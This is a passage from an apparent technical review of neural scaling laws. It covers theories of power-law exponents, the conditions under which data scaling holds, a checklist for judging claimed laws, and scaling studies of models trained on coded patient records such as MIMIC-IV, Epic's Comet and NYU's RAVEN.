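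The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters the model seemed to use for each. If the groups are quanta, Pythia's model-size exponent implies that their sizes should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the artificial puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1, so the agreement on real text is only weak evidence for the theory. Loss on most individual tokens also improves in several steps as models grow, so the theory must assume that a typical token depends on many quanta.

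The theory also predicts that the data exponent is smaller than the model-size exponent, by the formula α_D = α_N / (α_N + 1). Michaud and colleagues compared this with published exponents but found the results too messy to tell whether the formula holds. The original Chinchilla exponents fit it fairly well: a model-size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the published value was 0.28. The refitted data exponent of 0.37 is too high to fit. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls, in this case with the number of training steps.

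### The dimension and spectrum of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives a power law from the geometry of the data. Real data usually vary in far fewer independent ways than their raw format allows, and the number of these ways is the intrinsic dimension, d. Suppose a network divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and fits a simple function in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many, and the error is proportional to the fourth power of the width. The loss then falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters.

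Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended this derivation from model size to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). As the number of training examples D grows, the distance from a new case to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent is also inversely proportional to the dimension d.

The prediction worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks on inputs of known dimension. It was less accurate for language, where the model-size exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured more than 90 inside a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is strictly a lower bound on the exponent, but a bound is a much weaker prediction than an exact value. They also measured a dimension of only about 7 within a single passage, so one dimension may not be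 enough to describe text. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious smooth space to divide up.

A related explanation uses the spectrum of the data. Statisticians can break the variation in a dataset into independent directions, and the spectrum lists the strengths of those directions from strongest to weakest. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the strengths fall roughly as a power law both in WikiText and in a set of small photographs. In their mathematical model, each additional training example helps the learner pick up a weaker direction, so the loss also falls as a power law, with an exponent that comes from the spectrum. The loss levels off where the power law in the spectrum ends, and purely random data give no such law.

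Bahri and colleagues showed that the two explanations are closely connected. For smooth functions, the dimension of the data determines how fast the spectrum falls, with a lower dimension giving a faster fall. In their experiments on images, switching datasets or adding noise to the inputs changed the exponent a lot, but merging categories into broader ones did not change it.

The mathematics of the spectral explanation assumes that features stay fixed during training, but real networks learn their features. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) measured how learning progressed in Llama-style models trained on simple stories. The models learned strong directions before weak ones, and larger models reached weaker directions than smaller models did. Models with frozen features stalled while the others kept improving. The explanation therefore seems broadly right, but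 an exponent calculated for fixed features may be wrong for a language model.

### Power laws from data that have none

The context, frequency and spectrum explanations all assume a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on data without one. They drew about 50,000 random links between some 8,000 points, generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and trained the models to predict the next point. Most points in such a network have a similar number of links, and correlations along the sequence fade exponentially, so nothing in the data follows a power law. The loss still fell as a power law in the amount of training data, with an average exponent of 0.75.

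The curve is close to a power law partly because of ordinary statistics. Anyone could learn the walk by counting how often each point follows each other point, and the expected loss from errors in those counts shrinks as 1/D, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The same pattern would appear in almost any simple counting task. The transformers improved more slowly than this counting method would.

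In another series of experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on simplified versions of web text:

| Training data | Average data exponent | Average model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that keep only the statistics of adjacent tokens | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
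| Real web text | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The data exponent is reportedly fairly stable at around 0.5. It drifts downwards as the text becomes more realistic, but the standard deviations are between 0.05 and 0.09, so the drift is hard to interpret. The model-size exponent changes far more.

These results show that a power law in the loss does not prove that the data contains one, but they do not refute Cagnetta and colleagues' theory. On a random walk, the current point contains everything useful for predicting the next one, so a longer context does not help. All of the improvement must come from predicting better with context the model can already use. In their theory, the error that this reduces shrinks as P^(−δ). On real text, a model could improve both by using longer contexts and by predicting better from those it already uses, and the slower improvement would set the exponent.

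*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) goes further and places the cause in the network itself. A function called softmax turns a network's internal scores into probabilities. When it has to put nearly all the probability on one option, the signal that drives learning fades as a power law. In toy models, this alone made the loss fall with an exponent of 1/3, close to the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.37, without any power law in the data. If this mechanism dominates in large models, fields would share an exponent and differ only in the constant that multiplies the power law. The subtitle of *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), "If Exponents Are Fixed, Time to Understand Coefficients," reflects this possibility.

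### What the explanations imply for clinical notes

The experiments above used stories, encyclopedia articles, web text, images and artificial data, so applying them to clinical notes is a matter of inference. The explanations point to different things to look for:

| Explanation | The curve for notes would be steeper than for web text if... |
|---|---|
| Usable context | distant parts of a record stay strongly correlated, or context settles the next token quickly |
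| Frequency of skills and facts | common skills and facts cover a larger share of the text, with fewer rare ones |
| Dimension or spectrum | notes vary in fewer independent ways |
| Softmax | never, since the exponent would be the same and only the constant would differ |

The curve for medical text could be argued to be either steeper or flatter. If doctors copy passages from one note to the next, correlations could fade slowly. If β were 0.70 instead of 0.88 and γ stayed at 0.325, the exponent would rise from 0.185 to 0.23, and halving the excess loss would take about 20 times as much data instead of about 42 times. But medicine also has many rare diseases, drugs and abbreviations, which would make the curve flatter under the frequency explanation.

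Narrow fields can have steep curves. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of about 0.54 for models trained on molecules and attributes it to a low intrinsic dimension. Different kinds of ordinary prose may be more alike. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) found that the influence of earlier words falls roughly in proportion to distance in ten collections of text and speech, with little sign of real differences between the collections. This is some reason to expect written notes to resemble other prose, but it is weak evidence about coded records, which are not prose.

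The comparison between TinyStories and WikiText is the most direct evidence that the exponent depends partly on the data. Cagnetta and colleagues used the same vocabulary size and similar networks for both, yet the exponent ranges for the two datasets do not overlap, either as predicted or as first fitted. By the predicted exponents, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 137 times as much for the encyclopedia articles. The same improvement can therefore take about three times as much data on one collection of English text as on another, so a curve measured on web text may not hold for clinical notes.

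All of the explanations suggest that loss on clinical notes should follow some power law, at least over a limited range, which supports the premise that loss on a field's own records falls predictably. But none can yet give the exponent without measurements on those notes, so a hospital that wants a forecast would have to fit the curve to its own records.

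## The conditions under which the law holds

A data scaling law describes how test loss changes when only the amount of data changes. Researchers design their experiments carefully to meet this condition. Kaplan and colleagues stated their law only for large models trained on a limited dataset with early stopping, and they drew every subset from the same collection of web pages. A hospital that adds records year by year can't count on meeting these conditions.

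### A model large enough for its data

If a model is too small, its limited size flattens the loss curve as data grows. For a model with 100 million parameters, Kaplan's joint formula predicts that going from 200 million to 23 billion training tokens lowers the loss from 3.30 to 2.77 nats, and that unlimited data would lower it only to 2.76. On a log-log plot, a straight line through the first two values has an exponent of about 0.037, compared with 0.095 for a model that is large enough. Someone who saw only that line might wrongly conclude that the text was unusually hard to learn from.

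A model that is too small can also limit the gains from more data outside language. Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, trained networks to estimate the properties of a magnetic material from simulated images. For one property, the data exponent ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 and mostly rose with network size, although the images were the same. Researchers can check for this limit by training a much larger model on the largest dataset. If the loss drops noticeably, the smaller model was the limit.

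### Tuned training that stops in time

Čadež and Kim also found that the loss of their large networks followed a clear power law only when they lowered the learning rate gradually during training. At a fixed rate, the loss fluctuated from one dataset size to the next.

Poor tuning can also produce a clean-looking but wrong exponent. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) measured how strongly loss depends on data quality at several learning rates. The exponent was 0.39 to 0.40 at two sensible rates, 0.18 at a rate too high for stable training, and 0.04 at a rate so low that the models barely learned.

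Stopping late does the most harm on small datasets, because models overfit those first. It inflates the loss at the left end of the curve and makes the whole curve look too steep. Kaplan and colleagues stopped early, but they used the same protection against overfitting at every dataset size. They warned that they had not studied small datasets thoroughly and that better settings might change their results. (How much the repeated passes themselves add is a separate question.)

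### Test text that resembles the training text

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their web-trained models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Loss was higher on this other text, but it also fell as the models grew, and the gap stayed roughly constant or widened very slowly. The gap depended only on how well a model did on the kind of text it was trained on, not on how long it had trained. If this were true of all text, fields with few records would benefit, since progress on web pages would carry over in full to their records, with only a fixed gap in loss.

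That experiment varied model size, not the amount of data. Subramanyam and colleagues varied the data, and their fits agree fairly well with its result. On a second text that the models had not trained on, the data exponent was 0.397 instead of 0.395, while the loss floor rose from 3.44 to 4.55 nats. The two fits imply that the extra loss on the second text shrinks only from about 1.19 nats at 100 million training tokens to 1.12 at 10 billion.

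In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) used 21 test collections, including biomedical abstracts and legal opinions. They found that every constant in the formula depended on the test text, whereas a constant penalty would change only the floor. However, some of their fits put the floor at practically zero, which is impossible for real text and would distort the exponents, so the result does not conclusively rule out a constant penalty.

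None of these experiments used data as different from web text as coded patient records. The penalty stays constant only if what the model learns from more web text also helps on the other text. This is plausible for notes written in full sentences, since grammar and general medical knowledge carry over, though local abbreviations and templates don't. It is doubtful for sequences of diagnosis and billing codes, because more web pages would teach a model little about which code comes next. The loss on those sequences would probably level off early and stay high.

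Hospitals also differ from each other. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports that replacing one hospital's training data with data from a second hospital raised AUROC at the first by 0.06, but the same replacement at a third hospital lowered it by 0.04. Large drops were more common than gains. Adding records from other hospitals may therefore not produce any of the improvement that a hospital's own learning curve predicts.

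### Quality that stays the same as data grow

Subramanyam and colleagues added a quality term to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, Q) = A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ) + E

Q runs from just above 0 to 1, where 1 means fully clean data, and γ sets how much quality matters. To measure γ, they took 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text and damaged between 0 and 50 percent of the samples. In each damaged sample, they swapped half the tokens for random ones. Q is the share of samples left alone, so damaging a quarter of them gives Q = 0.75. A small model then made one pass over each dataset, with three repeats. The average test losses were:

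| Training tokens | No damage | 20% of samples damaged | 50% of samples damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.87 | 3.95 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.67 |

The fitted γ was about 0.40 in the first experiment and about 0.17 in the second, which was on translation. Subramanyam and colleagues take values below 1 to mean that models are robust and that the effective amount of data shrinks more slowly than data quality.

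For language modelling, that reading looks wrong. In the formula, Q^γ multiplies D^β, not D, so the effective amount of data is D × Q^(γ/β). Both exponents are about 0.40, so their ratio is about 1, and damaging half the samples was about as bad as deleting them, even though half the tokens in each damaged sample were still correct. Damage did less harm in translation, where the ratio is about 0.7, so damaging half the sentence pairs left the equivalent of about 62 percent of the data.

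Suppose a hospital starts with 100 million tokens of its best notes and expands to a billion by adding poor ones, until half the samples are as bad as the damaged ones here. On these figures, loss would fall from 4.40 to 3.95 instead of 3.82, and the exponent, measured on loss above the fitted floor of 3.44, would be 0.27 instead of 0.40, though the curve could still look smooth.

The experiment's good fit is weak evidence for the law, because each quality level has only three dataset sizes and three constants to fit (B, β and the floor). Almost any curve that flattens smoothly would fit. The experiment also used only one model size per task, and random token swaps are a crude stand-in for the faults of real records, such as a wrong diagnosis copied from an old note.

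Copying causes a different problem, because a repeated passage can be accurate and still add little. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that when a dataset contains many similar samples, returns diminish faster than the usual power law predicts. The paper adds a decay factor to the formula to account for this. The factor would likely apply to an archive full of copied-forward notes.

### Choosing which data to keep

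If examples differ so much in value, choosing them well should make error fall faster as data is added. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that, in principle, careful selection can make error fall faster than any power law.

When a very simple classifier learns to separate two categories with a flat boundary from randomly chosen examples, its error follows a power law, falling in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Most new examples lie far from the boundary and add less and less information. Training only on the examples closest to the boundary, which are the hardest, changes how error falls. If the share of examples kept is fixed, error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the power law, but the exponential fall can continue if that share shrinks as the pool grows.

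Improvement faster than a power law depends on a nearly perfect ranking of the examples. When the model that ranks them has a decision boundary 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24 percent of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent. Beyond these limits, improvement follows a power law again.

Sorscher and colleagues found better-than-power-law curves in image classifiers too, but most of the ranking methods they tried did poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best methods let them discard about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example generally fail when they keep 30 percent of the data or less, the range where the largest gains should be.

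Scarce data poses a more basic difficulty, because the exponential curve counts only the examples kept, and a developer needs an ever larger pool to choose them from. Pruning saves compute, and perhaps labelling, but it doesn't create records. With a small pool, in theory it is better to keep the easy examples, because the hard ones encourage overfitting. All the methods also made rare categories rarer, which Sorscher and colleagues had to correct for. In medicine, those categories could be rare diseases.

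Later work on language models has mostly found that data selection changes the constants of a power law. Ardalani and colleagues made 23 versions of Common Crawl by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite pages, and trained over 2,000 models on them. Both the exponent and the multiplying constant varied across versions. A larger exponent tended to come with a larger multiplying constant, so the datasets' curves often crossed, and the best dataset at small scale was often not the best at large scale. The researchers applied each filter once, before training, so they did not test the exponential prediction.

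*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on 670 million tokens of Common Crawl with training on five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of the data. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered data eventually overtook all five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, it looked as if the unfiltered data would never overtake four of the five. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order, apparently because related words still appeared together.

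This result may differ from the finding that damaged samples add nothing because Subramanyam and colleagues used a small model and a single pass, while Mohri and colleagues used larger models and many passes. A large model may be able to distinguish junk from text and learn something from both. A hospital with a small archive and plenty of compute would thus have some reason to keep its untidy notes. But Mohri and colleagues expect that false text that looks reliable could still do harm, and a confident misdiagnosis fits that description.

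### Curves that bend

Even when all these conditions are met, the slope itself may change. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of error, x is the amount of data and a is the floor. The slope is c₀ before the break at x = d and c₀ + c₁ after it. A smaller f makes the break sharper.

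A good fit over two orders of magnitude can't rule out a break. Suppose the exponent is 0.3 up to a billion tokens and 0.1 afterwards, with f = 0.5, and a researcher has measured the loss from 1 million to 100 million tokens. At 100 million, the broken curve is 0.1 percent above the straight line. If the excess loss there is 1 nat, the curves differ by 0.001 nats. Kaplan and colleagues put the random variation between runs at about 0.02 nats, so the researcher can't tell the curves apart. At 10 billion tokens, the straight line predicts an excess loss of 0.25 nats, but the true value is 0.40.

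Čadež and Kim found a power law that held from 224 to 28,672 examples, a factor of 128, but broke down when they used up to four times as many. For one of the three properties, the likely cause was the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic. For the other two, the improvement slowed.

After a break, error can also fall faster than before. When Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, the error fell much more steeply beyond about 415 training examples. Although they averaged over 1,000 runs at each size, they could forecast the rest of the curve only with results from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed results up to about 415 examples. More runs on small datasets would not have helped, because the points before a sharp break contain almost no information about it.

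On the evidence so far, breaks in the power law are not very common for ordinary test loss. The broken power law gave the best forecast on 15 of 20 language tasks, but its advantage was mostly in translation and task scores. For the test loss of five language models, a plain power law with a floor was within 0.2 percent on the held-out points. Adding one break also doubles the number of constants from three to six, and a small archive may not provide enough points to fit them.

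### A fit, a forecast and a law

People use "scaling law" to mean three different things. One is a pattern in completed training runs. For example, loss fell by about 6 percent with each doubling of the data between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of WebText2. Later runs can't make this claim false, because it only describes past results.

The same formula predicts a loss of 1.46 nats at a trillion tokens if every condition above continues to hold. There is reason to doubt this forecast, since the refitted Chinchilla formula puts the irreducible loss higher, at 1.82. The comparison is loose because the two formulas were fitted to different text with different tokenizers.

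Kaplan and colleagues knew that their forecasts would eventually fail, because two of them were incompatible. Their compute rule predicted that loss would fall as C^(−0.05), where C is compute. It also predicted that data would grow so slowly that, by the data law, loss could fall only as about C^(−0.03). The two predictions meet at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and the researchers wondered whether a model at that point would have learned everything reliable in text. The conflict probably arose because their exponent for data growth was too low. If data grow as C^0.5, as Chinchilla's results suggest, the data law allows loss to fall as C^(−0.048), and most of the contradiction disappears.

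Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling papers and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a forecast can extend. Most papers that reported the number of data points in a fit used fewer than 50. From pools of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of one version of Common Crawl would work better than training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 24,000 times as much data as their largest pool and about 26,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so the estimate is interesting but too speculative to plan around.

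The third meaning is a law that must hold, like a law of physics. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, but said they had no solid theory behind them, which made it hard to know when to trust the formulas. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives scaling laws from how redundant the data are, but like the earlier spectral explanation, it assumes a power law in the data's spectrum. As Zhao puts it, a fitted power law "summarizes a regime" but does not by itself identify the mechanism.

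The first premise of the argument about scarce data requires only forecasts that work for roughly the next tenfold increase in a field's records, so the argument doesn't depend on a law in this strong sense.

### A checklist for any claimed data scaling law

1. How many dataset sizes are there, and how far apart? A power law with a floor has three constants, so three sizes prove almost nothing. Five or more sizes over at least two orders of magnitude, with repeated runs, would be a reasonable minimum.
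2. Would a larger model have done better on the largest dataset? If nobody tried one, the curve may describe the model.
3. Did the researchers tune the learning rate and the protection against overfitting at each size, and stop at the lowest loss on held-out data?
4. Does the horizontal axis count unique tokens, or repeats as well?
5. Are the smaller datasets random subsets of the largest? If they are earlier or cleaner collections, quality changes along the curve.
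6. Does the test text come from the place where people will use the model? For patient records, this means the same hospital or a deliberate test at a different one.
7. Which formula did the researchers fit, and how uncertain are the exponent and the floor? Most methods give only a single best estimate, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025).
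8. Did they predict the loss of a larger run before looking at it? Zhao recommends this test, along with a check for patterns in the errors. Errors that are all positive at one end of the curve suggest a bend.
9. How far beyond the largest dataset does the forecast go? A factor of ten is ordinary, and a factor of a thousand is speculation.
10. Can anyone else redo the fit? Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 19 came with analysis code and 17 with the scores or models behind the curve.

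## Scaling measured on patient records

To test whether loss on a field's own records falls predictably as the number of records grows, researchers could simply train models on 10,000, 100,000 and a million patients and plot the test loss. Four teams have published scaling studies of coded hospital and insurance records since 2025, but only one varied the number of patients. The other three varied model size and length of training, which mainly shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two.

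### How a patient's history becomes tokens

All four teams used the coded part of the record and left out doctors' notes. A program puts each patient's events in order of time and translates every event into one or more tokens from a fixed list. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, a team led by Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, used a scheme that would treat an imaginary diabetes patient like this:

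| Event | Tokens |
|---|---|
| An office visit begins | "office visit starts", then the department's specialty |
| Diagnosis of type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar (code E11.65) | "E11", "65" |
| A blood sugar test with a very high result | the name of the test, "highest tenth" |
| Prescription for metformin (code A10BA02) | "A10", "BA", "02" |
| Four months pass | "3 to 6 months" |

Splitting the codes lets rare diagnoses and drugs share tokens with common ones, so the vocabulary has only 7,105 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more in GPT-style models for text. Test results lose some detail because the scheme keeps only which tenth of all results a value falls in. Training then works as it does for text.

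The choice of tokens affects the loss in ways unrelated to medicine. Epic's records give only the day of a diagnosis, so the program puts diagnoses from the same day in random order. Three diagnoses have six possible orders, which adds ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats to the total loss of even a perfect model, no matter how much data it is trained on.

Writing codes out in words causes the opposite problem. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) replaced each code with its name in ordinary words and trained a model on the resulting text. The training loss soon fell almost to zero because the model had memorised the names and could complete each one after its first token. The average loss then mostly reflected these trivial predictions. Models trained on this text were also worse at predicting breast cancer than models trained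 on the codes.

### How simulated futures give a risk estimate

A model that predicts the next event can also continue a patient's history. To estimate the risk that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, researchers give the model the history up to the moment of discharge. It generates one token at a time, each drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities, until it produces a new admission or a death, or until its time tokens add up to more than 30 days. The researchers repeat this many times and count:

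estimated risk = simulations that end in a new admission / all simulations

If 5 of 20 simulated futures include a new admission, the estimated risk is 25 percent. The same model can estimate the risk of a stroke within three years or of death in intensive care, without any training for those tasks.

The method is flexible but noisy. With 20 simulations, the estimate can only be a multiple of 5 percent, and for a patient whose risk under the model is 20 percent, it is typically off by about 9 percentage points. This noise puts some patients in the wrong order, which lowers AUROC even when the model's probabilities are good. Epic's team found that scores rose with the number of simulations and began to level off at around 64. Predictions of rare diseases were especially sensitive to how many simulations were run.

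### A plateau on MIMIC-IV

The earliest of these studies, *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, came mainly from Microsoft Research. It used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients admitted to the emergency department or intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. The researchers built timelines for 267,773 patients and kept about 267 million tokens for training. Half of the training timelines had 308 tokens or fewer, but the longest had almost 218,000.

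They trained models with between 1 million and nearly 1 billion parameters. For the smaller ones, they used the IsoFLOP method from the Chinchilla study, fixing the compute and looking for the model size with the lowest loss. They trained the models with 28 million parameters or more until the loss on held-out patients began to rise, and kept the best version. With 20 simulations per case, the models predicted readmission this well:

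| Parameters | AUROC for readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.679 |
| 3 million | 0.704 |
| 6 million | 0.716 |
| 9 million | 0.740 |
| 28 million | 0.742 |
| 56 million to 256 million | 0.739 to 0.747 |

Going from 1 million to 9 million parameters raised AUROC by 0.061. A further 28-fold increase raised it by 0.007, which is within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that the larger models had too little training data. According to their fit, a model with more than 28 million parameters should train on over 10 billion tokens, which is at least 37 times as many as the researchers had.

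That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 10 billion figure includes repeated tokens, while the 267 million figure counts only unique ones. The best ratio in this study was reportedly close to 1,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the 9-million-parameter model would process about 9 billion tokens, or 34 passes over the same patients. By this standard, it also had far too little fresh data, yet it still clearly outperformed the 6-million-parameter model.

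Overfitting is better evidence for the researchers' explanation. The larger models' loss on held-out patients fell to about 0.85 and then rose, which more patients would have delayed. But all of them reached nearly the same lowest loss as the 9-million-parameter model, which would also happen if 0.85 were close to the irreducible loss. In that case, more patients would stop the overfitting without improving the predictions much.

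Other causes are also possible. The researchers used common default settings for every model size instead of tuning each one, and the noise from 20 simulations held down all the scores. Scarce data remains a reasonable hypothesis, but the researchers never tested it directly by varying the amount of data. They could have trained the same models on a quarter and a half of the patients. If loss was still falling steadily between half the patients and all of them, scarce data would be the likely cause.

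### Comet and 118 million patients

Epic's study used Epic Cosmos, a collection of records from more than 300 million patients at 310 health systems, most of them in the United States. The records have no names or other direct identifiers, and only health systems that contribute records can use the collection. The team kept adults who had at least two face-to-face visits within two years, which left 118 million patients and 151 billion tokens. The training set had 136 billion of those tokens, about 500 times as many as MIMIC-IV provided. The data covers ordinary office visits as well as emergencies.

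The team ran IsoFLOP experiments at four compute budgets, with ten model sizes from 2 million to 1 billion parameters. They then used the fitted curves to choose the size and training length of three models, which they named Comet:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Passes over the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet-S | 62 million | 90 billion | 0.7 |
| Comet-M | 119 million | 160 billion | 1.2 |
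| Comet-L | 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 12.5 |

The last column is calculated from the other figures because the methods description does not give the number of passes. Dividing by all 151 billion tokens would give about eleven passes for Comet-L, but would wrongly include the patients the team reserved for testing.

The best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, 50 times Chinchilla's. If it holds for larger models, a model with 10 billion parameters would have to process 10 trillion tokens, or about 74 passes over the largest training set of this kind. The 118 million patients in that set account for 8.5 billion of the 16.3 billion visits and other encounters in Cosmos, so using all of Cosmos would roughly double the data at best.

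The team tested Comet on 78 tasks and compared it with models trained for one task each on up to 5 million patient histories. The strongest of these was usually XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. It used only counts of each token in a patient's history and ignored their order. Comet-L won or tied on most of the 78 tasks, but its record was uneven:

| Task | Comet-L against the best single-task model, by AUROC |
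|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Higher (0.770 against 0.717) |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease within two years | Higher on 4 of 5 |
| Outcomes after a change in blood pressure drugs | Equal or higher on 6 of 10 |
| First diagnosis of a disease within two years | Higher on 1 of 6 |
| Diagnoses after a change in cholesterol drugs | Lower on all |

The poor results on first diagnoses may come from the simulations rather than from what the model learned. Each disease occurred in fewer than 1.5 percent of patients, and Comet ran 60 simulations per patient. A patient with a 1 percent risk has a 55 percent chance of not developing the disease in any of them. A patient with a tenth of that risk usually doesn't develop it in any either, so both often score zero. XGBoost calculates a probability for each patient directly, so it can give the two different scores. Comet-L did better than the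 single-task models on all six diseases by a different measure, which rewards few false alarms among the patients ranked at highest risk.

Nobody has explained the cholesterol results. Noise is a less convincing reason for them because these outcomes were more common and the team ran 80 simulations per patient. Comet-L still reached an AUROC of 0.93 for chronic heart failure within a year. It seems that, for some predictions, a simple count of past diagnoses and drugs captures most of the useful information, and that a model trained on a hundred million patients can fail to improve on it.

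Still, Comet's scores rose with scale on nearly every task. The team plotted scores against loss for Comet-S, Comet-M and unfinished versions of both, then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve on which a score improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. They left Comet-L out of the fit to test whether the curve would predict its scores. Scores changed smoothly with loss, and on most tasks they had not yet reached their ceiling. The loss at which scores improved fastest differed for each task.

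However, these plots show training loss. After 12 passes over the same patients, a model can reduce its training loss partly by memorising them. Comet-L was trained on 136 unique tokens per parameter, so it probably could not memorise much, and memorisation cannot explain better scores on patients outside the training set. But the premise is about loss on unseen records, which *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* does not plot against the number of patients.

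Comet weakens the idea that models of patient records naturally stop improving at around 28 million parameters, because all three Comet models are larger than that and each did better than the one before. This fits the theory that MIMIC-IV was too small, although the larger Comet models also trained for longer. The gain for readmission may be modest. Comet-L's AUROC of 0.770 is slightly above the best MIMIC-IV result of 0.747, despite 500 times as much training data. The two figures come from different patients and slightly different definitions of readmission, so the gap does not measure the value of the additional data.

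### RAVEN and the number of patients

Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, measured scaling on records of 1.29 million patients from NYU Langone Health in New York, about 902,000 of them for training, with roughly 428 million tokens. They trained models of eight sizes on random samples of 10, 25 and 50 percent of the training data and on all of it. Each model went over its data 10 to 20 times, until the loss on held-out patients stopped falling. This suits a hospital better than a fixed compute budget, because a hospital can rent more computers but has a limited number of patients.

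Their model, RAVEN, differs from the others in two ways. It predicts the whole set of diagnoses, drugs and test results at the next visit, so it does not have to guess their order. It also gives less weight in the loss to events the patient has already had. Chronic conditions such as high blood pressure reappear at visit after visit, and a model can reach a low loss by copying them forward. Each earlier appearance halves an event's weight, down to a minimum, so a diagnosis that has already appeared three times counts for an eighth as much as a new one.

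To get a risk estimate, the researchers ask RAVEN about an imaginary visit two or five years ahead and read off the probability of the disease. They scored this on seven diseases, including dementia, heart failure and two cancers, and ignored cases that doctors diagnosed within the first year. The averages were:

| Share of training data | Best model size | AUROC at two years | AUROC at five years |
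|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 million | 0.755 | 0.723 |
| 25% | 47 million | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| 50% | 47 million | 0.764 | 0.740 |
| 100% | 144 million | 0.780 | 0.752 |

The best model size was the same for the three smaller samples partly because the sizes tested were far apart. The closest sizes to 47 million were 14 million and 144 million. In curves fitted to the losses, the best model size increased with each larger sample.

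Gao and colleagues conclude that more patients would probably help more than more parameters. The table alone cannot support this, because the last row changes both at once. But they also trained the model with 47 million parameters on all the data, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Change | Gain in AUROC at two years | Gain at five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the data, with 47 million parameters | 0.020 | 0.026 |
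| 18 times the parameters (47 million to 849 million), with all the data | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The conclusion therefore holds, at least for models that are already this large. But among small models, going from 0.7 million to 2.8 million parameters raised the five-year score by 0.042, more than any increase in data did. The researchers also write that performance levels off and even declines beyond 144 million parameters, but in their detailed results the 849-million-parameter model does just as well (0.781 against 0.780 at two years).

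The gains from data are uncertain because they are not much larger than the noise. At two years, the score was lower with half the data than with a quarter of it. At five years, for no obvious reason, a model with 5.8 million parameters scored 0.023 lower than one with 2.8 million, a difference almost as large as the effect of ten times the data. The published margins of error cover only the choice of test patients, not random variation between training runs, which repeating each run a few times would have helped measure.

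RAVEN supports the prediction that models improve with more data, but it does not establish the shape of the curve. Gao and colleagues did not fit a power law to loss against data, and say they lacked the additional records needed to trace one. Four dataset sizes within a factor of ten would not be enough to distinguish a power law from most other smooth curves.

The RAVEN researchers also trained three models on the same patients to predict one token at a time, and estimated risk from 64 simulations, much as in the MIMIC-IV and Comet studies. These models had average two-year scores of 0.626 to 0.662, against 0.780 for RAVEN, and running up to 256 simulations did not close the gap. The choice of method made a difference of at least 0.118, about six times the gain from the tenfold increase in data. Some of this difference may reflect how well the researchers built the rival models. Still,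 a health system that cannot get more patients may gain a lot from a better way of training on the ones it has.

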